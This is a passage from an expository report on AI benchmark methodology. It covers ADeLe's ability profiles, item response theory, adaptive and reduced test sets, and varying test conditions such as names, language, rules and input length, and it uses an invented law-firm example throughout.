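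The model scored 59.1% on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, and 61.8% on the easier Olympiad set. GPQA requires less reasoning than the Olympiad set but much more knowledge of natural and applied science, so a tester who treated all these scores as measures of reasoning would have misread the GPQA result.

### From demand levels to abilities

Zhou and colleagues define a model's *ability* on a scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning should therefore solve about half of level-4 logic problems, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. The definition follows a tradition in psychological testing that also underlies item response theory, a family of statistical models that jointly estimate the difficulty of test items and the ability of test takers.

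Most items demand several things at once. If a model fails a chemistry problem that needs level 2 in science and level 5 in logic, the failure reveals little about its knowledge of science. Items that demand only one thing would be ideal, but hardly any exist. Covering every combination of six levels on 18 scales would take about 100 trillion items.

When Zhou and colleagues estimate success at a given level of one demand, they use only the items on which no other demand is higher. Their supplement gives examples for the ability to identify relevant information. A question about population rates 2 on this scale and no higher than 2 on any other, so they keep it. They leave out two other items that also rate 2 on this scale because each rates higher on another scale, one at 3 and the other at 5.

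For each scale, they then calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a smooth S-shaped curve that falls as demand rises. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural sciences, the selection step left 3,785 of the 16,108 items. The model got 62% of them right, and the curve gave an ability estimate of 4.3. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the level-5 items, the average score would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the estimate of 4.3.

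For this reason, Zhou and colleagues say that an ability, unlike a score, does not depend on which items the tester used. That is true for copies of the same items, but it is too strong as a general statement. The selection step removes items on which another demand is higher than the one being measured, but keeps those on which another is just as high. A level-4 science item may also need level-4 logic, and the estimate will change with how often the two occur together in the set. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that the method depends on these correlations.

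In a comparison of 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length were better at logical and quantitative reasoning, at identifying relevant information, and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. In two model families, the largest model was little better than the second-largest on nearly every scale.

### A worked example

In the 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues give a small example of how profiles can explain a failure. A hypothetical system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The last column below gives the value of a standard S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), where *x* is ability minus demand.

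| Scale | Ability | Demand | Ability minus demand | Chance of meeting this demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | +3 | 95% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | +2 | 88% |

Zhou and colleagues predict that the system will fail because its second ability is too low. If that ability rose to 4, or the second demand fell to 2, the system would have a 50% chance of meeting that demand. Raising the third ability would make almost no difference.

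This prediction assumes that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. If it could, the plain average of the four chances, 67%, would suggest success. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of combining the chances across all 18 scales and unguessability. An average that gives extra weight to low values best distinguished successes from failures. It gives about 57% for the four chances in the example, so their own formula does not support the confident prediction of failure. The example shows how to diagnose a failure, but the formula does not reliably give the probability of one.

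### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

To improve predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of the 15 models. Each program uses an item's 19 ratings to estimate the chance that its model will get the item right, without running the model. They paired items the model got right with items it got wrong, and scored the program by the share of pairs in which it gave the correctly answered item the higher chance. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

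The programs averaged 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on whole tasks left out of the training data, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. The predicted chances of success were also close to the actual rates, with average errors of about one, two and four percentage points, respectively.

For comparison, two other methods used the text of the questions instead of the ratings. A small language model trained to predict success did about as well as the programs that used ratings on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new ones. A simpler program, which used numerical summaries of the words in each question, fell to 0.74. On new benchmarks, both lost much more accuracy than the programs that used ratings. Once GPT-4o had produced the ratings, training on them took about four seconds on an ordinary processor, while training the language model took about 300 hours on a specialised chip.

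In a tougher comparison in the supplement, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5 and used that single number to predict success. They also tried Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts tasks by the kind of thinking required, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas, and a set of six everyday uses of language models, such as summarising and reviewing work.

| What the prediction used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
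|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| One rating of difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Bloom's taxonomy | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Six everyday uses | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Six everyday uses and difficulty | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The kind of use a task belonged to was little help in predicting whether a model would succeed at it. A map of uses can still help testers identify which tasks matter.

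ADeLe predicted failures much better than a single difficulty rating on familiar tasks, but its advantage was only about 0.05 on new benchmarks. The advantage was smaller still for OpenAI's o1, which had the highest overall score of the 15 models. When DeepSeek-V3 provided the ratings, ADeLe's predictions on new benchmarks scored 0.80 for GPT-4o but 0.67 for o1, and a single difficulty rating from GPT-4o also scored 0.67 for o1. ADeLe's 18 scales explain failures in a way that one number cannot, but they may not predict a strong model's failures on unfamiliar material any better.

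### Gaps in ADeLe's own coverage

ADeLe has few items that require understanding other people or reasoning about physical space. Most of its items rate 0 on both scales. Among the items where no other demand was rated higher than spatial reasoning, the models did no worse on those that required more spatial reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to there being so few such items. Whatever the reason, a high spatial ability score in an ADeLe profile is weak evidence that a model reasons well about space.

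ADeLe's rules for choosing tasks excluded long conversations, negotiations and essays, because each item must have one correct answer that a program can check. They also excluded tasks with images and tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps. ADeLe therefore cannot support a claim that a model would make a good mediator or could manage a software project.

All 15 models also date from early 2025 or before, and o1 already got 84% of the items right. Zhou and colleagues had very few good items at level 5 or above, and the best models solved many of them. Any estimated ability above 5 thus depends on extending a curve beyond the data, and testing current models would presumably require many harder items.

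GPT-4o rated the demands, helped decide which items were faulty, helped grade the answers, and was also one of the models under test. The researchers removed about 12% of the remaining items because GPT-4o and another grading model did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. This probably reduced grading errors, but it may also have removed the kind of ambiguous question that people often ask in practice. In a check of 100 graded answers, 98 had been graded correctly.

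### How to find a gap in a set of tests

A tester can find many gaps by comparing the tasks that a claim covers with the tasks in the test.

1. List the groups of tasks that the claim covers before looking at any available benchmark. It helps to use two maps, such as a log of real work and a list of abilities, because one may include something that the other leaves out.
2. Draw a random sample of real tasks from each group, and rate what they demand. Rate the test items on the same scales, without telling the raters which set an item came from.
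3. Compare the two sets, level by level. Look for levels with few or no test items, and for demands that always occur together in the test but not in real work.
4. Write or collect new items for the gaps that matter, or narrow the claim to exclude them.
5. Collect failures from actual use. If one does not belong to any group on the list, the list itself is incomplete.

The law firm might rate its clause requests by how much logical reasoning they need and compare them with the questions in its test. The figures in this example are invented.

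| Logical reasoning needed | Share of real requests | Share of 400 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 or 1 | 40% | 70% |
| Level 2 | 30% | 27% |
| Level 3 | 20% | 3% |
| Level 4 or above | 10% | 0% |

A model could get every test question right and still fail every request at level 4 or above, which would limit its success rate in the office to 90%. The test also has only 12 questions at level 3, too few to judge a fifth of the firm's work well. The firm could add questions at level 3 and above, or claim only that the model reliably finds clauses when the request needs little reasoning.

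## Choosing the questions within each task

The law firm now knows which levels of reasoning its test neglects. It could write thousands of requests at each level, but some would be more useful than others. If every model on the market can find the termination clause in a two-page lease, asking for it does not help the firm choose between them. A question that no model can answer does not help either. To rank models, the firm needs questions that stronger models usually get right and weaker ones usually get wrong. It may need quite different questions to check a claim about one model.

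### How much an item reveals

Item response theory describes an item by how hard it is and how sharply it separates strong test takers from weak ones. In the widely used two-parameter model, the chance *P* that a model gets an item right is

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* (theta) is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. The item's discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The value of *b* comes from the answers of models already tested, whereas the demand levels of Zhou and colleagues come from an item's text.

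Researchers estimate these numbers by running many models on all the items and using a program to find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best account for the pattern of right and wrong answers. The calculation assumes that success on the benchmark depends on a single ability and that, among models of equal ability, getting one item right does not make success on another more likely. The scale has no natural zero, so researchers often put the average model at 0 and make one unit a standard deviation. A model with an ability of 1 is therefore above most of the others, but researchers cannot tell from that score what share of the firm's requests it could handle.

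An item's *information*, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), measures how much the answer narrows down the estimate of ability. The table gives the information for four items when the model's ability is 1.

| Item | Discrimination *a* | Difficulty *b* | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | 1.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.56 |
| Too easy | 1.5 | −2 | 99% | 0.02 |
| Too hard | 1.5 | 4 | 1% | 0.02 |
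| Well matched, but discriminates poorly | 0.3 | 1 | 50% | 0.02 |

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With 25 well-matched items, the total is about 14.1 and the standard error is 0.27. With 25 of the easy items, the total is only 0.61 and the standard error is 1.28, so the tester could hardly tell an average model from an excellent one. Matching the precision of the 25 well-matched items would take about 575 easy ones.

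A model with an ability of 1 would get all 25 easy items right about 76% of the time, and a model with an ability of 3 would do so about 99% of the time. On the well-matched items, however, the weaker model would average 12 or 13 right answers and the stronger one about 24.

Models with the same percentage score can also get different ability estimates. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher estimate did better on the harder items, which also discriminated better, meaning that they separated strong models from weak ones more sharply. When two models answer the same items, the two-parameter model gives more weight to a right answer on a hard item only if that item discriminates better.

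### Adaptive testing

A tester does not know a model's ability in advance, so cannot pick well-matched items at the start. An adaptive test finds them along the way, as some computerised school examinations do:

1. Start with a provisional estimate of the model's ability, usually 0.
2. Give the model the unused item that carries the most information at that estimate.
3. Update the estimate after the answer.
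4. Repeat until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

The table shows the first three items of an invented test. All items have a discrimination of 1.5, and the tester first assumes that abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Item | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate of ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | Right | 0.49 | 0.82 |
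| 2 | 0.5 | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.1 | Right | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The estimate moves less as evidence accumulates, and the test would need about two dozen items to bring the standard error down to 0.27.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this procedure to follow models during training, when developers test the same model repeatedly. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of items in six benchmarks from the published results of 102 models. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 stages of training, and checked how well a ranking from a short test predicted the ranking on a different benchmark of the same ability.

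The predicted ranks were wrong by an average of 20.0 places with 10 random items and ordinary percentage scores, and by 10.1 places with 10 adaptive items. With 50 adaptive items the error was 8.8, slightly lower than the 9.1 for 500 random items. Much of this gain came from the scoring. With 100 random items, scoring by item response theory instead of percentages cut the error from 16.9 to 10.6, and choosing the items adaptively cut it only a little further, to 8.7. The choice of items had more effect on how much scores fluctuated between stages of training. With 100 items, adaptive selection cut an index of this fluctuation from 17.8 to 6.1.

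In one example, Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once the standard error was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. This took around 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

Li and colleagues instead tested finished models, using results from more than 3,000 of them on five benchmarks. They added a third parameter, *c*, for the chance that a weak model gets an item right, for example by guessing. The formula becomes *P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))). Their program chose at random among the five most informative items to avoid overusing particular kinds of item. It gave each model 30 to 500 items and stopped when the standard error fell to a set limit.

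With the strictest limit on the standard error, 0.1, the test used an average of 41 of the roughly 5,600 items in HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the likely continuation of a passage. The resulting ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by an average of 0.157. A true standard error of 0.1 would have given an average difference of about 0.08, so the test was less precise on this benchmark than calculated. The calculation treats the item difficulties as exactly known, but they are always estimates.

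### Fixed reduced sets

In an adaptive test, each question depends on the previous answer, so the tester cannot run them all at once, and two models may answer almost entirely different questions. Giving every model the same small, fixed selection of questions avoids both problems.

An early attempt, *Anchor Points* (2023), looked for a few items whose results would predict a model's answers to the rest. The predictions were good on average but poor for some models, whose pattern of successes differed from that of the models used to choose the items. Using models from several families to choose the items worked best.

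Two later sets, tinyBenchmarks from 2024 and metabench from 2025, rely on item response theory. The makers of tinyBenchmarks grouped items with similar statistics and picked a representative from each group, for a total of about 100 items per benchmark. The makers of metabench looked for the most informative items across several benchmarks. Both then use a statistical model to estimate the score on the full benchmark. Li and colleagues compared them with random and adaptive selection, with these results on HellaSwag:

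| Method | Items | Average error in ability | Average error in percentage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 0.240 | 2.4 points |
| tinyBenchmarks | 97 | 0.198 | 1.9 points |
| metabench, main set | 93 | 0.514 | 5.0 points |
| metabench, second set | 58 | 1.570 | 11.5 points |
| Adaptive, strictest limit | 41 | 0.157 | 2.0 points |

The fixed sets of questions varied in how accurately they estimated scores. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, metabench's main set of 154 questions gave the best estimate of the percentage score, with an error of 1.7 points.

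Li and colleagues claim that their adaptive test needs up to 90% fewer items than the full benchmark, but a tester with little money would more likely draw 100 random items than run the full benchmark. The adaptive test estimated percentage scores about as well as 100 random items did, using 41 items on HellaSwag, 48 on TruthfulQA and 70 on WinoGrande, which is 30% to 59% fewer. Its advantage was clearer for estimates of ability, but that comparison was biased in its favour because the "true" abilities came from the same statistical model that chose the items.

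In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried both adaptive testing and fixed sets of items on six safety benchmarks, where "ability" is a tendency to respond safely. They counted a small test as adequate if it ranked ten models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with a rank correlation above 0.90. Where adaptive testing met that standard, it needed at most 20% of the items, and only 0.1% on one benchmark. Fixed sets needed between 0.2% and 20%.

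These savings depend on item statistics estimated from few models. SafetyBench, one of the benchmarks, has 11,435 items, but only 29 models had taken it. Ten were set aside for checking, which left 19 for estimating how hard each item was and how well it separated stronger models from weaker ones. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, warn that item statistics from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples. Testing the same model repeatedly does not solve this, because it adds no new models.

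### When the difficulties go out of date

The greater danger is that difficulties estimated on older models may not hold for a much stronger one. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no earlier model could solve all get practically the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches these items, and their estimated difficulties don't show which are merely hard and which are almost impossible.

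The order of difficulty can also change. Suppose that, in the old records, 25 items all have a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1.5. Developers have since trained their models to check calculations, and half of these items are now as easy as items of difficulty 0, while the rest are as hard as before. A new model with an ability of 1 would get about 82% of the easier half right and 18% of the harder half, or 50% overall. The program would therefore estimate the model's ability as 2, with a standard error of 0.27 and no sign that anything was wrong.

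A random sample avoids this error because its percentage score estimates the score on the full benchmark, regardless of how hard earlier models found the items.

Evidence is limited on how much accuracy adaptive tests lose. On ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, Li and colleagues estimated item statistics from 2,998 models released before May 2024 and used them to test 322 later ones. The average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when the models were split at random, and the error in percentage score was 4.4 points, compared with 3.2. These losses are moderate, but the later models came from the same public leaderboard, so we can conclude little about using statistics from 2024 to test a leading model of late 2026.

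Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, found that simple random sampling generally worked well. They compared methods on 70 benchmarks, using between 2% and 50% of the items. On the 44 text benchmarks, estimates from random samples were wrong by an average of 3.47 percentage points, compared with 3.65 for tinyBenchmarks. Random sampling was also slightly more accurate on average for benchmarks with images and for those in which models act as agents.

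However, a few random samples gave badly wrong scores. Language models often have similar designs and training data, so they tend to fail on the same items. A sample with too few of those items makes nearly all the models look better than they are, and testing more models does not reveal the mistake. This error matters more for checking whether one model reaches 95% than for ranking models, since the scores shift in the same direction.

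To avoid such samples, the same researchers had a few cheap models answer a large random pool of items. They then drew many smaller samples from the pool and kept the one where those models' scores were closest to their scores on the whole pool. This reduced the average error on text benchmarks from 3.47 to 2.92 points.

### When each method works

In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on getting the result of a full benchmark from fewer tests. They found no reduction that is safe for every benchmark, and concluded that the right method depends largely on what information the tester already has. The table lists the main options.

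| Method | What it needs | Where it works well | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or stratified sample | A list of items | New kinds of model, or no earlier results | Small samples that happen to be too easy or too hard |
| Fixed set based on earlier results | Full results from many varied models | Repeated tests of similar models | New model families and large jumps in ability |
| Set tailored to the model after a short trial | A cheap trial that reveals which earlier models it resembles | Expensive items | A misleading trial |
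| Adaptive test | Current item statistics, and time to run items in sequence | Frequent tests of models within the known range | Outdated statistics, or scoring that ignores how the program chose the items |
| Testing in stages until the result is clear | A stopping rule that allows for repeated checks | Clear winners and clear failures | Close contests, which may take almost the full benchmark |

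The stopping rule in the last row must account for repeated checking. Suppose a tester calculates an ordinary 95% margin of error after every item and stops as soon as the result looks decisive. Each check is another chance for luck to produce a wrong verdict, so the risk of one rises well above 5%. Valid rules do this by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

The effort of building a reduced set also has to be weighed against the savings. For a hypothetical benchmark of 5,000 items, collecting answers from 100 models to estimate the difficulties would take 500,000 answers. If the resulting adaptive test uses 50 items where a random sample would use 400, it saves 350 answers per model, so it would have to test about 1,430 models to save as many answers as it took to build. It becomes worthwhile much sooner if the 500,000 answers have already been published, as they sometimes are on public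 leaderboards, but someone still has to keep the statistics up to date.

The survey by Ling and colleagues recommends trying a question-selection method on models that weren't used to build it, including later models if the tester plans to use it on those. It also recommends comparing the method's error with that of a random sample of the same cost. If the method's reduced set of questions does no better, the tester can use the random sample.

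### Why a good set for ranking can be wrong for checking a claim

Spagliardi and colleagues saved 99.9% of the prompts on AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts covering 314 categories of risk. The remaining 0.1% is about six prompts. Six well-chosen prompts may be enough to put ten models in roughly the right order, but they leave at least 308 categories untested for any one model, so they can't support a claim that a model responds safely across all 314.

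The statistical model fills this gap by assuming that a single tendency to respond safely lies behind every answer. If so, a tester can infer an AI model's behaviour on all the other prompts from a few informative ones. But a claim about coverage is partly a claim that no category is an exception, so a tester who relies on this assumption takes for granted much of what the test was supposed to show.

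Removing items that don't help rank models can also hide rare failures. An item that nearly every model passes is useless for ranking, and Li and colleagues removed items that more than 95% of models got right. For their fixed sets, Spagliardi and colleagues removed items on which the models hardly differed. Because they had at most 82 models per benchmark, their cutoff removed exactly the items on which all the models had behaved alike, including any dangerous request that every model had refused. If a new model complies with one of those requests, its developers would want to know, but the reduced set would not include that request.

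An adaptive test is also a poor way to measure how often failures occur. It selects items the model has about an even chance of getting right, so an excellent model still fails many of them. To convert these results into a failure rate for ordinary work, the tester must again rely on the statistical model, whose predictions are hardest to check for easy items that almost every AI model gets right.

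A random sample from the tasks in the claim gives a direct answer, but it has to be large. If a model fails 1% of requests, there is a 66% chance that 41 random requests will include no failures. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 random requests without a single failure. For a limit of 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000.

Searching where failures seem likely can find them sooner. A tester might concentrate on requests where the model's confidence seems low, or on groups of requests that have already produced many errors. The proportion of failures in a sample targeted this way is a poor guide to the overall failure rate, unless the tester records how likely each request was to be chosen and weights it accordingly.

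### Matching the selection to the purpose and the budget

Evaluators should decide the purpose of a test before choosing its questions, because a method that saves money on one task can make another task impossible. The item counts below assume that each item is an independent random draw.

| Purpose | With a small budget | With a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Check a success rate, such as 95% | 400 random items, for a margin of about 2 percentage points | 1,600 random items, for a margin of about 1 point |
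| Show that failures are rare | 100 random items without a failure, which support only "below 3%" | 300 for "below 1%" or 3,000 for "below 0.1%", plus a separate search for failures |
| Show that a claim holds for every group of tasks | A few items from every group, including easy ones, and a narrower claim | Enough random items in each group to judge it separately |
| Rank many models similar to earlier ones | A fixed reduced set that has worked on recent models | The full benchmark for models too close to separate |
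| Follow one model through training | An adaptive test with current item statistics | The same test with a stricter limit on the standard error |
| Test a model much stronger than earlier ones | A random sample, with extra items from the hardest groups and weights to correct for them | The full benchmark, whose results can also update the difficulties |

To test its 95% claim, the law firm should therefore draw questions at random from the clause requests its staff actually make, stratified by contract type and the reasoning required. It should keep the easy requests, even if every model has passed them so far, because the claim covers them too. If the firm later wants to compare twenty models every month, it can use the accumulated results to build a shorter test for that purpose.

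## Varying the conditions of the test

A random sample of the law firm's requests shows how often a model finds the right clause in unaltered contracts. A claim that the model can find clauses in general also implies that its results stay the same when irrelevant details change, and change predictably when relevant ones do. A model that succeeds when the tenant is named Smith should also succeed when the tenant is named Okonkwo. If the notice period in a lease is changed from 30 days to 60, the model's answer should change from 30 to 60 as well.

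The claim being tested determines which features are irrelevant. The language of a word problem is irrelevant to the claim that a model can add, but not to the claim that it can read English. If a developer claims that a model works reliably on any input of up to a million tokens, length should make no difference within that range.

### CheckList

Software engineers test a program by feeding it many small inputs and checking that it behaves as it should. In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues applied this practice to language systems in a method called CheckList, which has three types of test. The systems they tested included commercial ones that judge whether a customer's message is positive or negative.

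| Type of test | Example with customer messages | Example with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: a simple case that any competent system should get right | "The food was not good" is negative | Find the rent in a one-page lease |
| Invariance: change something irrelevant, and the answer should stay the same | Replace "Chicago" with "Dallas" in a complaint about a flight | Replace the tenant's name |
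| Directional expectation: change something relevant, and the answer should move in a known direction | Add "You are lame" to a message, which should not make it more positive | Raise the monthly rent, which should raise the total due |

One team that had already tested its commercial system extensively still found new bugs with CheckList.

The tester does not need to know the right answer to run an invariance or directional test, only how the answers to the two versions should be related. So the law firm could run these tests on thousands of real requests that no lawyer has answered. But passing an invariance test proves little by itself, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to both versions also passes.

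Testers should compare the two versions question by question. Suppose a model gets 90% of the original questions right, and 90% of the same questions with new names. If it fails the same questions both times, the names make no difference. If it fails entirely different questions, the results have changed on a fifth of the questions, although the average is the same. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so some answers will differ even when the questions haven't changed. Testers can estimate how many by asking the original questions twice.

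### Wording, format, names and numbers

Rewording a question is a fair invariance test only if the meaning stays the same. "Does the lease have a break clause?" and "Can the tenant leave early?" seem equivalent, but a tenant may have a right to leave early without a break clause. Changing the answer format from a sentence to a table can also lower a model's score only because the scoring program is bad at reading tables.

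The best-known test of changed names and numbers is *GSM-Symbolic*, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, did only slightly worse.

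They also added irrelevant remarks to the problems. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Remarks like this lowered scores by up to 65%. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, fell by 17.5%.

These results are strong evidence that the models of 2024 could not reliably solve school problems in every form, but weaker evidence that they were only repeating memorised solutions. New numbers can make a sum harder, and school problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so a careful pupil might also wonder whether to leave the small kiwis out of the total.

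### Language

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on questions about long documents in English and Chinese. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 44.46 out of 100 in English and 36.86 in Chinese. GLM-4.6, from a Chinese company, scored 56.50 in English and 59.92 in Chinese. GPT-5's scores in the two languages were close, at 73.24 in English and 71.97 in Chinese.

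The benchmark uses naturally occurring documents in each language, not translations, so one set may be harder than the other. A difference in difficulty could explain a gap for any single model, but it cannot explain why some models do better in English and others in Chinese, so at least some of them must be sensitive to the language itself. To measure the effect for one model, a tester would need the same documents and questions in both languages.

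### Altered rules

A tester can also change the rules of a familiar task and tell the model the new rules. In ordinary base-10 arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right, 27 and 62 stand for 25 and 56. Their sum is 81, which is written as 100 in base 9. Someone who understands place value and carrying can do both sums, unlike someone who has only memorised base-10 sums.

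In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on altered versions of 11 tasks, including arithmetic in other bases, programming in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, but much worse than on the familiar ones. The researchers also asked the models simple questions about the new rules, to check that those that failed had understood the changes.

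People would also find base 9 harder, so these results do not show that GPT-4 could not add. But they count against a broader claim that it had learned a procedure for addition that works equally well in any base. The puzzles with a reshuffled alphabet also weakened claims about analogies, and the comparison with people was stronger evidence there, because people did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet.

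Later models still have trouble with unfamiliar rules. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks that depend on information in the input, such as the laws of an invented country or the syntax of a new programming language. Some of the material is real but obscure, and some contradicts what a model would have learned in training. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the material, a model solved less than 1%, so prior knowledge alone was rarely enough.

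CL-bench does not show how much of the difficulty comes from the unfamiliar rules, because it has no matching tasks with familiar ones. Its tasks are also hard in other ways, with an average of 16.6 expert-written scoring criteria each, and about half depend on the solutions to earlier tasks. Dou and colleagues found that models often did not use information in the input, and that they also handled long inputs and detailed instructions poorly. The low scores refute a claim that GPT-5.1 reliably learns new rules from a document, but they do not show whether the performance gap that Wu and colleagues found between familiar and altered rules has grown or shrunk since 2023.

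### One change at a time, or every combination

The simplest way to vary conditions is to start from a standard version of the test and change one feature at a time. With five features and three settings for each, this takes 11 versions. If the score drops in one of them, the tester knows which feature was responsible. A *crossed* design tests every combination of settings, which would take 243 versions. It can reveal problems that appear only when two or more features change together.

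The law firm might want to use a model for three tasks, in two languages, with short and long contracts. These invented scores are percentages of correct answers, with 100 questions in each cell.

| Task | English, short | English, long | German, short | German, long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a clause | 99 | 97 | 98 | 96 | 97.5 |
| Compare two clauses | 98 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 96.5 |
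| Add up payments | 98 | 95 | 96 | 55 | 86 |
| Average | 98.3 | 96 | 97 | 82 | 93.3 |

The overall average is 93.3%, but the model gets barely half the answers right when it adds up payments in long German contracts. If the firm had started with finding a clause in short English contracts and changed one feature at a time, it would have tested five of the 12 combinations and seen scores between 97% and 99%. Long contracts lowered the score by two points, German by one and adding up payments by one, so the firm would have expected about 95% with all three changes, which is 40 points above the actual score.

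The results support a claim that the model is right at least 90% of the time on an even mix of this work, but refute a claim that it is right at least 90% of the time on every kind. If the firm rarely adds up payments in long German contracts, it could exclude that task from the claim and use the model for everything else. The lowest score among many cells is sometimes low only by chance, but a model with a true rate of 95% would not score 55% on 100 questions by chance.

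Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, tested each of two tasks at four input lengths. In SQuAD, the model finds an answer in a single passage, while in HotpotQA, it combines facts from several. When the input grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD and from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA. The study is small, with 200 questions per task, and its longest inputs are about 0.2% of what GPT-4.1 can accept. Still, it illustrates why a tester cannot assume that the effect of length measured on one task will be the same on another.

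When a test crosses several conditions, the number of questions for each combination quickly becomes small. Chen and colleagues crossed 25 tasks with two languages and six lengths, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Their 1,500 questions gave them five for each of the 300 combinations. This is enough to compare the two languages, with 750 questions each, or the six lengths, with 250 each. But if answers are marked only right or wrong, a model with a true success rate of 80% would get three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time, so a low score on one combination would be weak evidence that the model does worse there.

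A tester can compromise between the two designs. With four features and three settings each, nine well-chosen versions of the test cover every *pair* of settings, compared with 81 versions for the full design. If the model does badly on one of the nine, the tester can then change one feature at a time to find out why.

Two features can also change together because one requires the other. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without an instruction to reason step by step. With the instruction, its score rose from 59.38 to 71.84 on the easiest questions and fell from 36.30 to 34.39 on the hardest. When they asked for reasoning, they also raised the limit on answer length from 1,000 tokens to 8,000. This was sensible, because reasoning takes space, but the difference in scores reflects both the instruction and the higher limit.

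### What counts as an effective length

Developers often advertise how long an input their models can accept. *RULER* (2024), by Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia, introduced a way to check how much of that length is useful. The benchmark has 13 tasks, most of them artificial, such as finding several hidden facts, following a chain of linked variables and picking out the most frequent words. Testers can produce each task at different lengths.

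Hsieh and colleagues set a threshold of 85.6%, the score of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on inputs of 4,000 tokens. They defined a model's *effective length* as the longest tested input at which its average score still exceeds that threshold. Every model had a claimed limit of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half of them stayed above the threshold at that length.

One version of GPT-4 scored 93.2% at 32,000 tokens, 87.0% at 64,000 and 81.2% at 128,000, its advertised limit. The threshold was Llama 2's score of 85.6%, so GPT-4's effective length was 64,000 tokens. It would have been 128,000 with a threshold of 80% and 32,000 with a threshold of 90%. Llama 2's score is a clear reference point, but a law firm has no particular reason to find it good enough.

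A fixed threshold also mixes up how good a model is at the tasks with how much worse it gets as the input grows. On LongBench Pro, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.50 at 8,000 tokens and 71.77 at 256,000. RULER's threshold would give the model no effective length, because it never reaches 85.6. But it kept 96% of its short-input score, so a threshold of 90% of that score would give it an effective length of at least 256,000 tokens. The questions in LongBench Pro are hard at any length, so the relative threshold is the better test of a claim that length makes no difference.

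Chen and colleagues conclude that models' effective lengths are often shorter than the advertised ones. One example is MiniMax-Text-01, which has an advertised limit of four million tokens but scored only 45.00 overall. They write that it fell behind most models with a limit of 128,000 tokens, although in their results only nine of those 25 models scored higher. The example does show that a higher limit doesn't guarantee better use of long inputs. However, an overall score can't show that a model gets worse as inputs grow, and the benchmark stops at 256,000 tokens, so it can't test a claim about four million.

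### What ATLAS found up to a million tokens

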